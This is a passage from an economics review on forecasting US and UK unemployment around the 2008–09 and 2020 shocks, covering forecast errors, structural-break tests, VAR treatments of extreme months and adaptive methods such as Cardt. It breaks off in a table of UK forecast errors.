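These are upper limits. BLS's *Update on the Misclassification that Affected the Unemployment Rate* points out that some absentees, such as business owners who had closed their businesses, belonged in "other reasons", and that others may not have expected to be called back. BLS did not correct the published rate because nobody had asked these people the follow-up questions, and because changing survey answers afterward could look like manipulation. Some critics accused it of manipulation anyway when the May rate fell, but the agency had been flagging the problem and estimating its size since March, as Brookings' *Who are the potentially misclassified in the employment report* notes.

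Even with the full correction for misclassification, unemployment fell unexpectedly in May, by 3.1 points instead of the published 1.4. Payroll employment, which this error did not affect because the count comes from employers, rose that month. The consensus forecast for May was 6.5 points above the published unemployment rate but only 3.4 points above the corrected one, so up to about half of the forecast error may have come from the survey.

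The worker-flow forecast also looks less accurate after the correction. Its predicted peak of about 16 percent was slightly above the published figure, but it may have been as much as 3.5 points below the true one.

People who gave up looking for work lowered the published rate too. The labour force shrank from 163 million in March to 156 million in April. If everyone outside the labour force who said they wanted a job had counted as unemployed, the rate would have been 19.8 percent in April and 17.9 percent in May. In the Federal Reserve's April report, its staff had warned that jobless people might be less likely to report looking for work, because many businesses had closed and benefit programmes had raised payments and waived their job-search rules. They said this could make the official rate lower than their forecast.

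### Forecasts for the end of the year

Even after the surprise in May, most forecasters expected a much slower recovery than the one that followed. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the panel predicted 11.0 percent unemployment for the fourth quarter, but the actual rate was 6.8 percent. Panellists also saw a 65 percent chance that unemployment would average at least 10 percent over 2020, but it averaged 8.1 percent.

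In June, the Fed policymakers' median projection for unemployment at the end of the year was 9.3 percent. In September, knowing that the August rate was 8.4 percent, they lowered it to 7.6 percent. The SPF panel also cut its forecasts in August and November, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) and *Fourth Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

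The Fed staff's forecast became less accurate as more data came in. In mid-April they expected unemployment of 7.9 percent in the fourth quarter, only 1.1 points too high. By mid-July, after two months of falling unemployment, they expected 8.9 percent, which was 2.1 points too high. According to the Federal Reserve's July report, spending and hiring had recovered earlier than the staff had expected, but infections had surged since mid-June and several large states were bringing back restrictions. The staff therefore cut their forecast for growth in the second half of the year from an annual rate of 15 percent to 12 percent.

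They were right to worry about the virus, since a much larger wave of infections arrived that winter. But they overestimated how much the virus would slow the return to work. They also assumed that Congress would pass another $1 trillion of stimulus by the end of July, and it passed nothing on that scale until late December. Unemployment fell faster than they predicted, even with less stimulus than they had assumed. One reason may be that businesses adapted. The staff had noticed in July that social distancing was holding back construction, manufacturing and car sales less than they had expected.

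The April report showed the uncertainty better. It gave four scenarios, with unemployment at the end of 2020 ranging from 5.8 percent if the virus faded early to 22.2 percent in a depression. The actual rate was between the optimistic scenario and the main forecast. For the end of 2021, however, even the optimistic scenario was too high, at 4.9 percent compared with an actual rate of 4.2 percent. This was partly because vaccines arrived sooner than expected. The optimistic scenario assumed a vaccine in the second quarter of 2021 and the main forecast assumed one in September, but Americans began receiving vaccines in December 2020.

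The table collects the main forecasts. Actual rates are as first published, and quarterly figures are averages of the three months.

| Forecast made (2020) | Forecaster | Forecast for | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb | SPF | 2020 Q2 | 3.5 | 13.0 | +9.5 |
| Feb | SPF | 2020 Q4 | 3.6 | 6.8 | +3.2 |
| 6 Mar | Fed Board staff | 2020 Q4 | 3.5 | 6.8 | +3.3 |
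| 24 Mar | St. Louis Fed economist | 2020 Q2 | 32.1 | 13.0 | −19.1 |
| 7 Apr | Chicago Fed | June | 15.2–19.2 | 11.1 | −4.1 to −8.1 |
| 17 Apr | Fed Board staff | 2020 Q4 | 7.9 | 6.8 | −1.1 |
| May | Şahin and Tasci | December | 7.5 | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| May | SPF | 2020 Q4 | 11.0 | 6.8 | −4.2 |
| 29 May | Fed Board staff | May | 18 | 13.3 | −4.7 |
| Before 5 June | Consensus | May | 19.8 | 13.3 | −6.5 |
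| June | Fed policymakers | 2020 Q4 | 9.3 | 6.8 | −2.5 |
| 17 July | Fed Board staff | 2020 Q4 | 8.9 | 6.8 | −2.1 |
| Sept | Fed policymakers | 2020 Q4 | 7.6 | 6.8 | −0.8 |

### Why unemployment fell so fast

The unemployment rate fell 8.1 percentage points in eight months, a drop that would have taken nine years at the average post-war pace of 0.9 points a year. It fell so quickly mainly because most of the unemployed still had an employer who expected them back. Of the 23.1 million people counted as unemployed in April, 18.1 million were on temporary layoff and only 2.0 million had lost their jobs permanently. In March, about 1.9 million of the 7.2 million unemployed were on temporary layoff.

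Someone on temporary layoff can return to work as soon as the employer reopens, but someone whose job is gone has to find a vacancy, compete with other applicants, and may need to change occupation. A model of the total unemployment rate cannot distinguish between these two groups. The next table compares the actual mix of the two groups in April with the reverse mix, assuming that a fifth of those on temporary layoff return to work each month, the number of other unemployed people stays the same, and the labour force stays at 156 million.

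| Mix in April | Rate in April (%) | Rate eight months later (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18.1 million on temporary layoff, 5.0 million others | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| 5.0 million on temporary layoff, 18.1 million others | 14.8 | 12.1 |

A regression on the total unemployment rate would give the same forecast in both cases. If its data came mostly from recessions in which employers cut jobs permanently, that forecast would be much closer to 12 percent than to 5 percent.

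The actual rate in December, 6.7 percent, was above the first of these figures because some firms never reopened and others cut jobs later in the year. The Hamilton Project (2020) noted in July that many of the April layoffs had been truly temporary, but that permanent job losses were now occurring too. Still, most of the improvement must have come from people returning from temporary layoff, because the number of unemployed fell by about 12 million between April and December, and only 5 million of those unemployed in April were not on temporary layoff.

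Forecasters could see the April breakdown in early May, before the SPF panel predicted 11.0 percent for the end of the year. But they had reason to be cautious. The "temporary" label recorded an expectation of recall, often a weak one. The Census Bureau had told interviewers to record "yes" if the pandemic left people unsure whether their employer would recall them within six months. A restaurant's staff could all be on temporary layoff in April and permanently out of work by August if the restaurant failed. The Fed's staff expected business failures, tight credit and cautious households to slow the recovery, as in earlier recessions. Government support, including loans that helped small firms keep paying their workers, probably prevented some of that damage, but nobody could be sure in May that it would be enough.

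### The opposite errors from 2008–09

Forecasters missed the start of the rise in unemployment in both the Great Recession and the COVID-19 shock, but their later errors went in opposite directions. From 2007 until mid-2009, they kept predicting too little unemployment. In 2020, they predicted far too little in February and early March, then too much for the rest of the year.

They also recognised the 2020 downturn much sooner. In 2008 most of them took until October to accept that a recession had begun, while in 2020 a single week of benefit claims convinced them. The recovery was harder to forecast in 2020. The SPF panel had forecast the first year of recovery after the Great Recession almost perfectly, but in May 2020 it overestimated unemployment two quarters ahead by more than 4 percentage points.

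Forecasters' experience of the Great Recession may have contributed to this. The Chicago Fed took its assumptions about claims and take-up from the worst months of that recession, and many forecasters seem to have expected a similarly slow recovery. That would have been reasonable if most of the unemployed had lost their jobs permanently.

As in 2008–09, the forecast errors in 2020 kept going in one direction. According to Şahin and colleagues, the published rate was below the consensus in every month from May to December. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low each month, the chance of eight forecasts in a row being too high is 1 in 256. Forecasters had good excuses for the first of these misses and for some caution over the summer, but by the autumn they had seen enough reports to know they were underestimating the speed of the recovery.

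## Were these structural breaks or very large shocks?

After a bad miss, a forecaster has to decide whether to keep the old coefficients. They will keep producing bad forecasts if there was a structural break, but if the shock was only very large, they are still the best guide to what comes next, and discarding them wastes decades of data. The evidence on 2008–09 is mixed, because most relationships in the US economy seem to have held but the one between output and unemployment did not. In 2020 the shock was enormous. For some months unemployment also fell much faster than the old coefficients implied, but a model that kept those coefficients was forecasting well again by December.

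Discarding old data makes a model's estimates less precise. A quarterly model fitted to data from 1959 to the third quarter of 2007 uses 195 observations. By mid-2011, a forecaster who used only the data since then had 15. The margin of error on a coefficient shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so it would be about 3.6 times as wide. A momentum coefficient of 0.6, give or take 0.1, would become 0.6, give or take 0.36. With a range that wide, the forecaster could not tell whether a rise in unemployment would fade almost at once or hardly fade at all.

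### Did the economy respond differently in 2008?

The main evidence for large shocks comes from Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*. They used a dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many series by a few shared influences, called factors:

x(t) = λ₁·f₁(t) + λ₂·f₂(t) + … + λ₆·f₆(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is one of 200 economic series, f₁ to f₆ are the six factors, and e(t) is the part of the series that the factors do not explain. Each series has its own loadings, λ₁ to λ₆, which measure how strongly it responds to each factor. The factors are weighted averages of 132 detailed series from across the economy, not including the total unemployment rate.

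Stock and Watson estimated the loadings from data up to the third quarter of 2007. They then predicted the series up to mid-2011 using those loadings and the later values of the six factors, but no other data from after that quarter. If the crisis had introduced a new kind of influence, or changed how series respond to the old ones, these predictions should have become worse.

The model fit unemployment slightly better after 2007, accounting for 89 percent of the variation in the quarterly change in the unemployment rate, compared with 84 percent before. After earlier business-cycle peaks, this share had ranged from 76 percent (1990) to 95 percent (1973).

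Formal tests also found little evidence of structural breaks. For each series, Stock and Watson tested whether the loadings had changed after the third quarter of 2007. With 1984–2007 as the comparison period, they detected a change in 12 percent of the series, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance if all the series were stable. Most of the series that showed a change were commodity prices, measures of money, or measures of how unemployment divides between short and long spells. Stock and Watson also found no sign that the unexplained parts of the series had started to move together, as they would if the model were missing a seventh "financial crisis" factor.

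Stock and Watson conclude that the Great Recession came from larger versions of familiar shocks, and that the economy responded to them much as it always had. In the fourth quarter of 2008, the surprises in housing starts, expected stock-market volatility and the cost of lending between banks were each about eight times their normal size.

The preview gave the imaginary forecaster most of the information a real one lacked, including a good deal about the labour market, so the result does not show that anyone could have forecast the recession with the old model. Stock and Watson acknowledge that tests on only 15 quarters may miss real changes, and that a new kind of shock could have had the same effects as the old kinds.

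Two economists who commented on the study were only partly persuaded. Alan Blinder asked when a difference in size becomes a difference in kind. He wrote that the earth's plates are always moving, "but somehow, earthquakes are different". He thought shocks of five or more standard deviations were more likely to mean that something almost unprecedented had happened.

Christopher Sims tested the "just large shocks" description with a monthly VAR fitted to data up to September 2007. From October 2008 to June 2009, many of the model's errors were very large and kept changing sign, so the shocks were not simply working their way through the economy as usual. The errors then returned to their normal size. Sims therefore called the description misleading, though he agreed that models fitted to historical data were still useful after the crisis. Quarterly data average out some of these swings, which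 may be why Stock and Watson's model looks more stable.

### The link between output and unemployment

A smaller model, closer to what many central banks use, leads to a different conclusion. *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable Since the Crisis?* (Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues, 2016) fitted a VAR to output growth, the unemployment rate, inflation and the Fed's interest rate from 1985 to mid-2015.

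They compared 33 versions of it. One had constant coefficients. In each of the other 32, all the coefficients could change once, at a different date in 2000–02 or 2005–09. All 33 versions started with the same probability, which the researchers then updated with the data:

P(version i) = Lᵢ / (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₃)

Lᵢ is the probability of the observed data under version i, averaged over the coefficient values considered plausible before seeing the data. The averaging penalises needless flexibility, because a version that could fit almost any data assigns each outcome a low probability.

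In the main specification, the probability of a break in the second or third quarter of 2008 was 97 percent, and the probability of no break rounded to zero.

A few huge shocks can look like a change in coefficients, so Aastveit and colleagues repeated the test with fat-tailed shocks, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. With the fattest tails they tried, the probability of a break was 82 percent in 2008 and 17 percent in 2007, leaving 1 percent for no break.

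That 1 percent is weaker evidence for a break than it looks. The no-break version started at only 1 in 33, or 3 percent, because the alternative had 32 possible dates, so the data shifted the odds against it by a factor of only about three. In the other five specifications, including another with equally fat tails, its probability rounded to zero, so the case for a break does not depend on this one. But the strength of that case does depend on how much probability the model gives to large shocks.

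To find out which series had changed, the researchers estimated the model on data up to mid-2008 and then fed in the actual path of output. Inflation and the interest rate mostly stayed within the range that the model implied, but unemployment first rose far more than output implied and later fell far faster. Adding payroll employment or a measure of credit stress to the model made little difference. The same exercise had worked fairly well for unemployment after the business-cycle peaks before the 1990–91 and 2001 recessions. The output figures dated from October 2015, so the early data errors that explain part of the Okun's law puzzle cannot explain this result.

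When the researchers let the coefficients change in mid-2008 and re-estimated the model on data up to 2015, unemployment stayed within the range. They argue that it would still have been outside if large shocks had been responsible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new model was fitted to those same years and had a second set of coefficients.

### Can both results be right?

They can, because the two models had different information. Suppose the change in unemployment over a year is

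Δu = −0.2·y + 0.5·z

where y is output growth minus its trend and z measures how hard firms are cutting staff. In an ordinary recession z is −0.6·y, so a regression on output alone finds Δu = −0.5·y, the two-to-one rule. In 2009 output growth was about 3 points below trend. With the usual amount of staff-cutting, z would have been 1.8 and unemployment would have risen by

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.5 points

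If firms instead cut much harder, so that z was 4.8, the rise would have been

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 3.0 points

which is what happened. A forecaster who knows both y and z gets this right with the old coefficients and finds no break. A forecaster who knows only y predicts 1.5 points, and if z stays out of line for several years, will find a break in the link between output and unemployment. Stock and Watson's preview was more like the first case, since their factors drew on many detailed series. Aastveit and colleagues fed in only output.

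The periods also differ. Stock and Watson's data end in mid-2011, so they exclude most of the surprisingly fast fall in unemployment that followed. The changes Stock and Watson did find in short and long spells of unemployment are consistent with a shift in the labour market.

Part of the disagreement is only about labels. In a factor model, the data determine only the product of a loading and a factor, not the size of each. If a series starts to move twice as much, either the factor or the loading could have doubled. Stock and Watson fixed the scale of the loadings, so extra movement shows up as bigger shocks. Aastveit and colleagues report that Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide instead fixed the scale of the factors and found that the loadings had changed drastically.

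For someone forecasting unemployment from output, the break is the more relevant finding, but knowing about it did not improve forecasts. Between mid-2009 and early 2015, none of the small models that allowed for changing coefficients did better than the four-variable VAR with constant coefficients, which had an RMSE for unemployment of 0.25 points one quarter ahead and 1.17 points four quarters ahead.

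### How one month can change a slope

In 2020 forecasters had a more basic problem, because a few months of data could ruin the estimates. Take the momentum model, in which next month's change in unemployment is b times this month's. Least squares estimates b by multiplying each month's change by the next month's, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared changes:

b = Σ Δu(t)·Δu(t+1) / Σ Δu(t)²

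Suppose the data contain 100 ordinary months. In each, unemployment moves by 0.2 points, and half of that carries over into the next month. The products of each month's change and the next month's carryover add up to 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2, and the squares of the monthly changes add up to 100 × 0.2² = 4, so b is 2/4 = 0.5.

In the rates as first published, unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points in March 2020 and 10.3 points in April, then fell by 1.4 points in May. The March–April pair adds 0.9 × 10.3 = 9.27 to the sum of products and only 0.81 to the sum of squares. The April–May pair adds 10.3 × (−1.4) = −14.42 to the sum of products and 106.09 to the sum of squares.

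| Data used | Sum of products | Sum of squares | Estimated b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ordinary months | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Plus March–April 2020 | 11.27 | 4.81 | 2.34 |
| Plus April–May 2020 | −3.15 | 110.90 | −0.03 |

When fitted to data through April 2020, the regression implies that each monthly change in the unemployment rate is more than twice the previous one, and it forecasts a rate of 39 percent for May. Once May's data is added, the same regression shows no momentum from one month to the next, because a single pair of months has 96 percent of the weight in the estimate.

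More data would take too long to solve this. If we ignore the other unusual months of 2020, bringing b back up to even 0.25 would take about 265 years of ordinary monthly data. Anyone who fits a model to this period therefore has to adjust for those few months.

The same thing happened to real models, even though they have more lags and other safeguards. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, fitted a monthly VAR with unemployment, employment, consumption and prices. When they treated March to May 2020 as ordinary data, the estimated response to a rise in unemployment became explosive.

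### Dropping, scaling or modelling the extreme months

The simplest treatment is to leave the extreme months out when estimating the coefficients. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, did this with a model of 11 monthly and quarterly series. They estimated it on data from 1964 to January 2020 and published new forecasts every month from April 2020, each starting from the latest figures. They recommend that future users drop only March to June 2020 from the estimation sample.

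In May 2020, the model's central forecast was for output to be more than 40 percent below its pre-pandemic level by the end of the year if the latest data were included in the estimation, and about 20 percent below if they were excluded. Both forecasts were far too pessimistic, the first absurdly so.

Lenza and Primiceri keep the extreme months but give them less weight. Their VAR has an extra term, v(t), which multiplies the size of all the shocks in month t. For a model with one lag, it is

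X(t) = C + B·X(t−1) + v(t)·s(t)

X(t) is the list of series, B contains the coefficients and s(t) the ordinary shocks. Before March 2020, v(t) is 1. March, April and May 2020 each have their own value, which the researchers estimate along with the model's other parameters. After May, the amount by which v(t) exceeds 1 shrinks by a constant percentage each month. To estimate the coefficients, they divide both sides of the equation by v(t), so a month whose shocks are 10 times the normal size gets a hundredth of the normal weight.

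The estimates of v were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. In the example above, the April estimate gives the March–April pair a weight of 1/4,900, and the May estimate gives the April–May pair a weight of 1/400.

| Data up to | b, equal weights | b, extreme months dropped | b, shocks scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| April 2020 | 2.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
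| May 2020 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dropping and scaling give almost the same coefficients, and so almost the same central forecasts. Lenza and Primiceri accept dropping the pandemic months to estimate coefficients, but object that doing so understates the uncertainty of forecasts. If the model is estimated without those months, its forecasts assume that the next few months will be as calm as the past.

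A rough calculation shows how much the assumed size of shocks matters. Suppose a forecaster in early June 2020 expects unemployment to stay at the May rate of 13.3 percent, and the typical monthly shock in normal times is 0.15 points. Over the seven months to December, the typical error would be √7 × 0.15, or 0.4 points. Suppose instead that shocks are 20 times their normal size in May and that the excess shrinks by 20 percent a month, which was Lenza and Primiceri's starting assumption. Shocks would still be five times their normal size in December, and the typical error over the seven months would be 4.1 points. Unemployment actually fell by 6.6 points, a miss that would be practically impossible with normal shocks but only fairly unlucky with the larger ones.

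The 20 percent decay was a guess, because there were no data to estimate it in the summer of 2020. Later evidence suggests that the bands stayed wide for too long. When Schorfheide and Song applied the method to their own model with data into 2021, the central forecasts were similar to those from dropping the months, but the bands were unreasonably wide in hindsight because the estimated decay was slow. Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, softened their criticism of dropping the data. They wrote in the 2020 version that this "vastly underestimates uncertainty", and in the journal version that it "may underestimate" it.

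Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens (2021) start from models in which the size of shocks drifts up and down over time, known as stochastic volatility. These models need no special date for the pandemic, but they usually assume that a rise in volatility lasts. According to Schorfheide and Song, the shocks of spring 2020 would therefore have kept the estimated volatility implausibly high for years. Carriero and his co-authors add a second way for a shock to be large. In outline, each month's shock is

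o(t) × σ(t) × s(t)

where s(t) is a standard shock, σ(t) is the slowly drifting volatility, and o(t) is 1 in most months but occasionally much larger. A large σ(t) widens the forecast range for a long time. A large o(t) affects only one month. The model estimates how much of each extreme month was due to which, and shocks with fat tails give it some further room.

This method narrows the forecast ranges considerably and is more accurate than stochastic volatility alone. It could also handle a future crisis without anyone specifying when the crisis began. Its weakness is that in April 2020 nobody could know whether the turmoil would last one month or many. Lenza and Primiceri's estimates suggest that May's shocks were still 20 times their normal size, so a forecaster who treated April as an isolated outlier would have been much too confident about May.

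### Why the unemployment forecasts stayed wrong

None of these treatments produced a good forecast of unemployment in the spring of 2020. At the end of April, Schorfheide and Song's model forecast an average rate of 5.2 percent for the second quarter, but the actual rate was about 13 percent. The latest unemployment figure available was for March, so the model had hardly any information about the shutdown. A month later, with the April figure included, it forecast a rate above 13 percent until the end of 2021, but the rate in December 2021 was 3.9 percent.

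*Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* (Ho 2021), a review for the Richmond Fed, considers three ways 2020 might have been different. The usual shocks could have been larger, a new kind of shock could have appeared, or shocks could have worked their way through the economy differently. Dropping and scaling both deal with the first possibility and leave B, the matrix of coefficients that determines how long shocks last, almost unchanged. Ho argues that B was the problem for unemployment. Because so many people were on temporary layoff, the shock faded faster than usual.

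The simple levels model from earlier gives an idea of how much faster. With a mean of 5.7 percent and the usual persistence of 0.97 a month, it forecasts a December rate of 12.8 percent from April's 14.7 percent. The actual December rate was 6.7 percent. Forecasting that would have required a persistence of about 0.76, which closes the gap to the mean by 24 percent a month instead of 3 percent.

Adopting a persistence of 0.76 permanently would have been a mistake. From an unemployment rate of 10.0 percent in October 2009, it forecasts 5.8 percent for December 2010, when the actual rate was 9.3 percent. The faster pace of recovery in 2020 depended on who was unemployed at the time and did not last, so it was not a structural break. A forecaster needed to change the coefficient for that recovery and then change it back.

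Treating the virus as a new shock did not solve the problem either. Ho describes a model by Primiceri and Tambalotti (2020) that took this approach but assumed the new shock would fade like earlier ones. Even the 95 percent range of its April forecasts excluded the rapid fall in unemployment. Ho would have allowed for a shorter-lived shock without assuming one, which would have widened the range toward a faster fall in unemployment. This seems sensible, but forecasters would have had to decide how likely a quick recovery was, with little past data to guide them.

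Some evidence suggests that the wider structure of the economy survived. Ho reports that Serena Ng (2021) added data on COVID-19 cases and hospitalisations to a large factor model and estimated it with and without the 2020 data. The most important factor was nearly identical either way. With the virus data included, the volatility of the remaining shocks peaked at about the level of earlier severe recessions. Carriero and his co-authors, using a model without virus data, found a peak about three times as high as in the Great Recession. But Ng first allowed every series to have a different average from March 2020 on, and removed most of the initial collapse. Her results therefore would not have shown a location shift, and they are mainly evidence that the series continued to move together as before.

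Schorfheide and Song's later forecasts are more direct evidence. Their July 2020 forecast for unemployment was still too high, and the actual rate fell outside the model's 90 percent range. Their December forecast was very accurate, even though the model's coefficients still came only from data before February 2020. They conclude that from July onwards the model was about as good as the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Matching the survey on unemployment was easy in the summer and autumn of 2020, because professional forecasters kept expecting too slow a recovery. The December result is more persuasive, though one accurate forecast could be luck.

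### What later evidence favours

Few studies have tested these treatments over a longer period, and hardly any of them cover unemployment. The journal version of Schorfheide and Song's study, *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024), reports the same pattern as before, with poor forecasts in the second quarter of 2020 and competitive ones afterwards. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares 19 VARs on US data up to the third quarter of 2025, including one that uses Lenza and Primiceri's scaling. But its ten series do not include unemployment, and its first forecasts start from the end of 2020, after the months when the choice of treatment mattered most. It therefore cannot show which treatment best forecasts unemployment through a crisis.

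The choice therefore still rests mostly on forecasts made in 2020 and 2021. For someone estimating a model today, dropping March to June 2020 seems good enough, since it gives nearly the same coefficients as scaling and is much simpler. During a crisis, dropping the extreme months is a poor choice because it makes the forecast range far too narrow. Scaling up the shocks is better, as long as the forecaster checks every few months whether the extra uncertainty is still justified. According to Ho, scaling made a large difference to the width of Lenza and Primiceri's forecast ranges in June 2020 and almost none by September.

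## Do models that adapt quickly forecast better after a break?

Models that adapt quickly forecast better after a lasting shift and worse after a one-time spike. In a detailed test on Britain in 2020, one-month-ahead forecasts from an adaptive method called Cardt missed the unemployment rate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for an economic model. Nearly all of that advantage came from April and May, when the government's furlough scheme held unemployment down while output collapsed. From June, when unemployment began to rise, Cardt did worse than the economic model every month.

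### Five ways to adapt

A model whose forecasts return to an old mean keeps missing in the same direction after the mean has moved. Forecasters have five main ways to stop these repeated errors.

A rolling window uses only the latest W observations and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. The rolling mean is

M(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + … + u(t−W+1)] / W

Suppose the average level of a series rises by 3 points and stays there. Six periods later, a 24-period window contains 6 new observations and 18 old ones, so the rolling mean is still 2.25 points too low (3 × 18/24).

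Exponential discounting keeps all the data but gives older observations less and less weight:

M(t) = λ·M(t−1) + (1 − λ)·u(t)

If λ (lambda) is 0.8, the latest observation gets a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and so on. The error after a 3-point shift shrinks by a fifth each period, so after six periods it is 3 × 0.8⁶, or 0.79 points. Setting λ to zero gives the no-change forecast, which adjusts fully to the shift after one observation.

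Differencing removes the mean from a regression altogether. The simple autoregression forecasts c + φ·u(t) for next period, and a period earlier it forecast c + φ·u(t−1). Subtracting one from the other cancels the constant c, which leaves a forecast of the change:

F(t+1) = u(t) + φ·Δu(t)

The forecaster estimates φ in the usual way and then takes the difference. In the earlier example, where the mean moves from 5 to 8 percent and the coefficient is 0.9, unemployment reaches 6.03 percent after four quarters, up 0.22 points from the quarter before. The old model forecasts a fall to 5.93 percent. The differenced version forecasts 6.03 + 0.9 × 0.22, or 6.23 percent, which equals the next quarter's rate in the example.

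An intercept correction leaves the model alone and adds its latest error to the next forecast:

corrected F(t+1) = F(t+1) + [u(t) − F(t)]

In this example, the old model's latest error is 0.3 points, and adding it to 5.93 also gives 6.23. The two methods are algebraically the same for a one-lag model when forecasting one period ahead.

The last approach is to let the coefficients themselves drift. In the simplest case only the mean does:

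u(t) = m(t) + s(t), with m(t) = m(t−1) + w(t)

Here w(t) is a small random change in the mean. After each observation, the forecaster moves the estimated mean by a fraction K of the latest error. K is larger when the mean moves more relative to the ordinary shocks s(t). If the variance of w is a twentieth of the variance of s, K settles at 0.2, and the method becomes the same as discounting at 0.8. With time-varying coefficients, the forecaster can use the data to help set the speed of adjustment separately for each coefficient. But these models have more to estimate, which may be why they did no better than a constant VAR for US unemployment after 2009.

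Exponential smoothing, also called discounting, was one of the older methods that did well in Enders and Prodan's comparison, though no single method dominated across the ten countries they studied.

### The price of speed

A forecast that reacts quickly to a shift also reacts quickly to noise. Suppose a series fluctuates around its mean with independent noise of variance σ². A forecast equal to the last value has an error of next period's noise minus this period's, so its error variance is 2σ². A 24-period mean averages out most of the past noise, which reduces the error variance to 1.04σ². A mean that discounts older values by a factor of 0.8 per period has an error variance of 1.11σ².

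The table gives the typical error (RMSE) when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the mean shifts by 3 points.

| Periods since the shift | 24-period mean | Discounting at 0.8 | Last value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.62 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 2.47 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.81 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| 24 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

The last value is much the best at first, but by the sixth period discounting has overtaken it.

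If the series jumps by 10 points for one period and then returns to normal, the last-value forecast for the next period is 10 points too high, the discounted forecast is 2 points too high, and the rolling mean is 0.4 points too high. But the rolling mean stays 0.4 points too high for 24 periods, and the discounted forecast also takes a long time to recover. Each method's errors add up to 10 points over time. The last-value forecast has the highest RMSE because its whole error falls in one period.

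The assumption of independent noise is too harsh on the last value as a forecast of unemployment. The US rate seldom jumps and returns the next month, and sampling error is small, so the no-change forecast costs little in accuracy. The penalty matters more for differencing and intercept corrections, because they carry the latest shock forward as if it would recur. In the quarterly model with a coefficient of 0.9, suppose a one-time shock raises unemployment by 1 point and the forecaster mistakes it for a shift in the mean. Adding 1 point to the equation in each of the next four quarters raises the year-ahead forecast by

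1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 points

The right speed therefore depends on how likely a jump is to last. Suppose unemployment has just jumped by 3 points. With probability p the jump is permanent, and otherwise it disappears next period. If the forecaster builds a fraction a of the jump into the forecast, the expected squared error, leaving out noise, is

p·(3 − 3a)² + (1 − p)·(3a)²

This is smallest when a equals p. Using only the last value (a = 1) is best only if the jump is certain to last. Discounting at 0.8 is best if one jump in five lasts, and a 24-period mean is best if one in 24 does. No fixed speed of adaptation suits both a recession that keeps raising unemployment for two years and a shutdown that ends within weeks.

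### A UK model that forecast a rise that never came

Castle and colleagues compared an economic model of UK unemployment with Cardt from January to September 2020. Leaving out the constant, the seasonal terms and two terms for wages, the economic model is

u(t) = 0.983·u(t−1) − 0.028·P(t) + 0.036·P(t−2)

P, a rough measure of how profitable it is to hire, is output growth over the past year plus inflation minus the long-term interest rate. When P falls, unemployment rises. The researchers fitted the model to data from February 2002 to December 2019, using a computer search to select a handful of variables from 621 candidates, which included one-time shifts and nonlinear terms. The selected model has no break, even in the financial crisis, and its typical monthly error was only 0.09 points.

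In April 2020, UK output was 28 percent lower than a year before. With a coefficient of 0.028, that fall adds about 0.8 points to the forecast of April's unemployment rate. The forecast was 0.82 points too high, so the output term accounts for nearly all the error.

Unemployment stayed low because of the furlough scheme, which paid 80 percent of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, counts people temporarily away from a job as employed, including furloughed workers. About 7.9 million people were temporarily away in April 2020, compared with the usual 2 to 2.5 million. If the extra 5.5 million or so had counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been about 16 percentage points higher. Much of the contrast with the United States therefore comes from classification, since Americans on temporary layoff count as unemployed.

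This forecast failure was unusual because the model predicted a shift that did not happen. The correlation between P and the annual change in unemployment was −0.61 from 1998 to 2019 and 0.03 in the first nine months of 2020. Re-estimating the model with the 2020 data changed the coefficient on P from −0.028 to −0.003, so the re-estimated model would have forecast poorly in any later recession without a furlough scheme.

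The researchers also gave the model the actual value of P for the month it was forecasting, which no real forecaster would have had. This made its forecasts worse. When they used Cardt to forecast P instead, the error for April fell from 0.82 to 0.25 points, because the forecast of P happened to miss the collapse in output. The forecasts of P then missed the rebound, and the unemployment forecast for July, made three months ahead, was wrong by 1.72 points.

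### How Cardt did

Cardt (Calibrated Average of Rho, Delta and THIMA) starts by averaging three simple forecasts. Delta extends the recent average change, after removing unusually large changes. Rho is an autoregression, but if its coefficient is close to 1, the program sets it to exactly 1 so that the forecast doesn't return to an old mean. THIMA halves the recent trend and adds an intercept correction. Cardt then adds the averaged forecasts to the series as if they were real data, fits a richer autoregression to the lengthened series, and uses the fitted values as its final forecast.

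The researchers developed Cardt before the pandemic, after entering a competition to forecast 100,000 series, so they did not design it to fit 2020. They also used it to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths. A forecast of Italian deaths using data up to 5 March 2020 was soon far too low, but one using one more day of data was close. Unemployment forecasts cannot recover that fast because the figures are monthly and come out after a long delay.

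The table shows the size of the errors in one-month-ahead forecasts of UK unemployment, in percentage points. The "lockdown correction" adjusts the economic model for March to May, and the last column gives the error for a simple average of the economic model's forecast and Cardt's.

| Month (2020) | Economic model | Model with lockdown correction | Cardt | Model and Cardt averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
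| January | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
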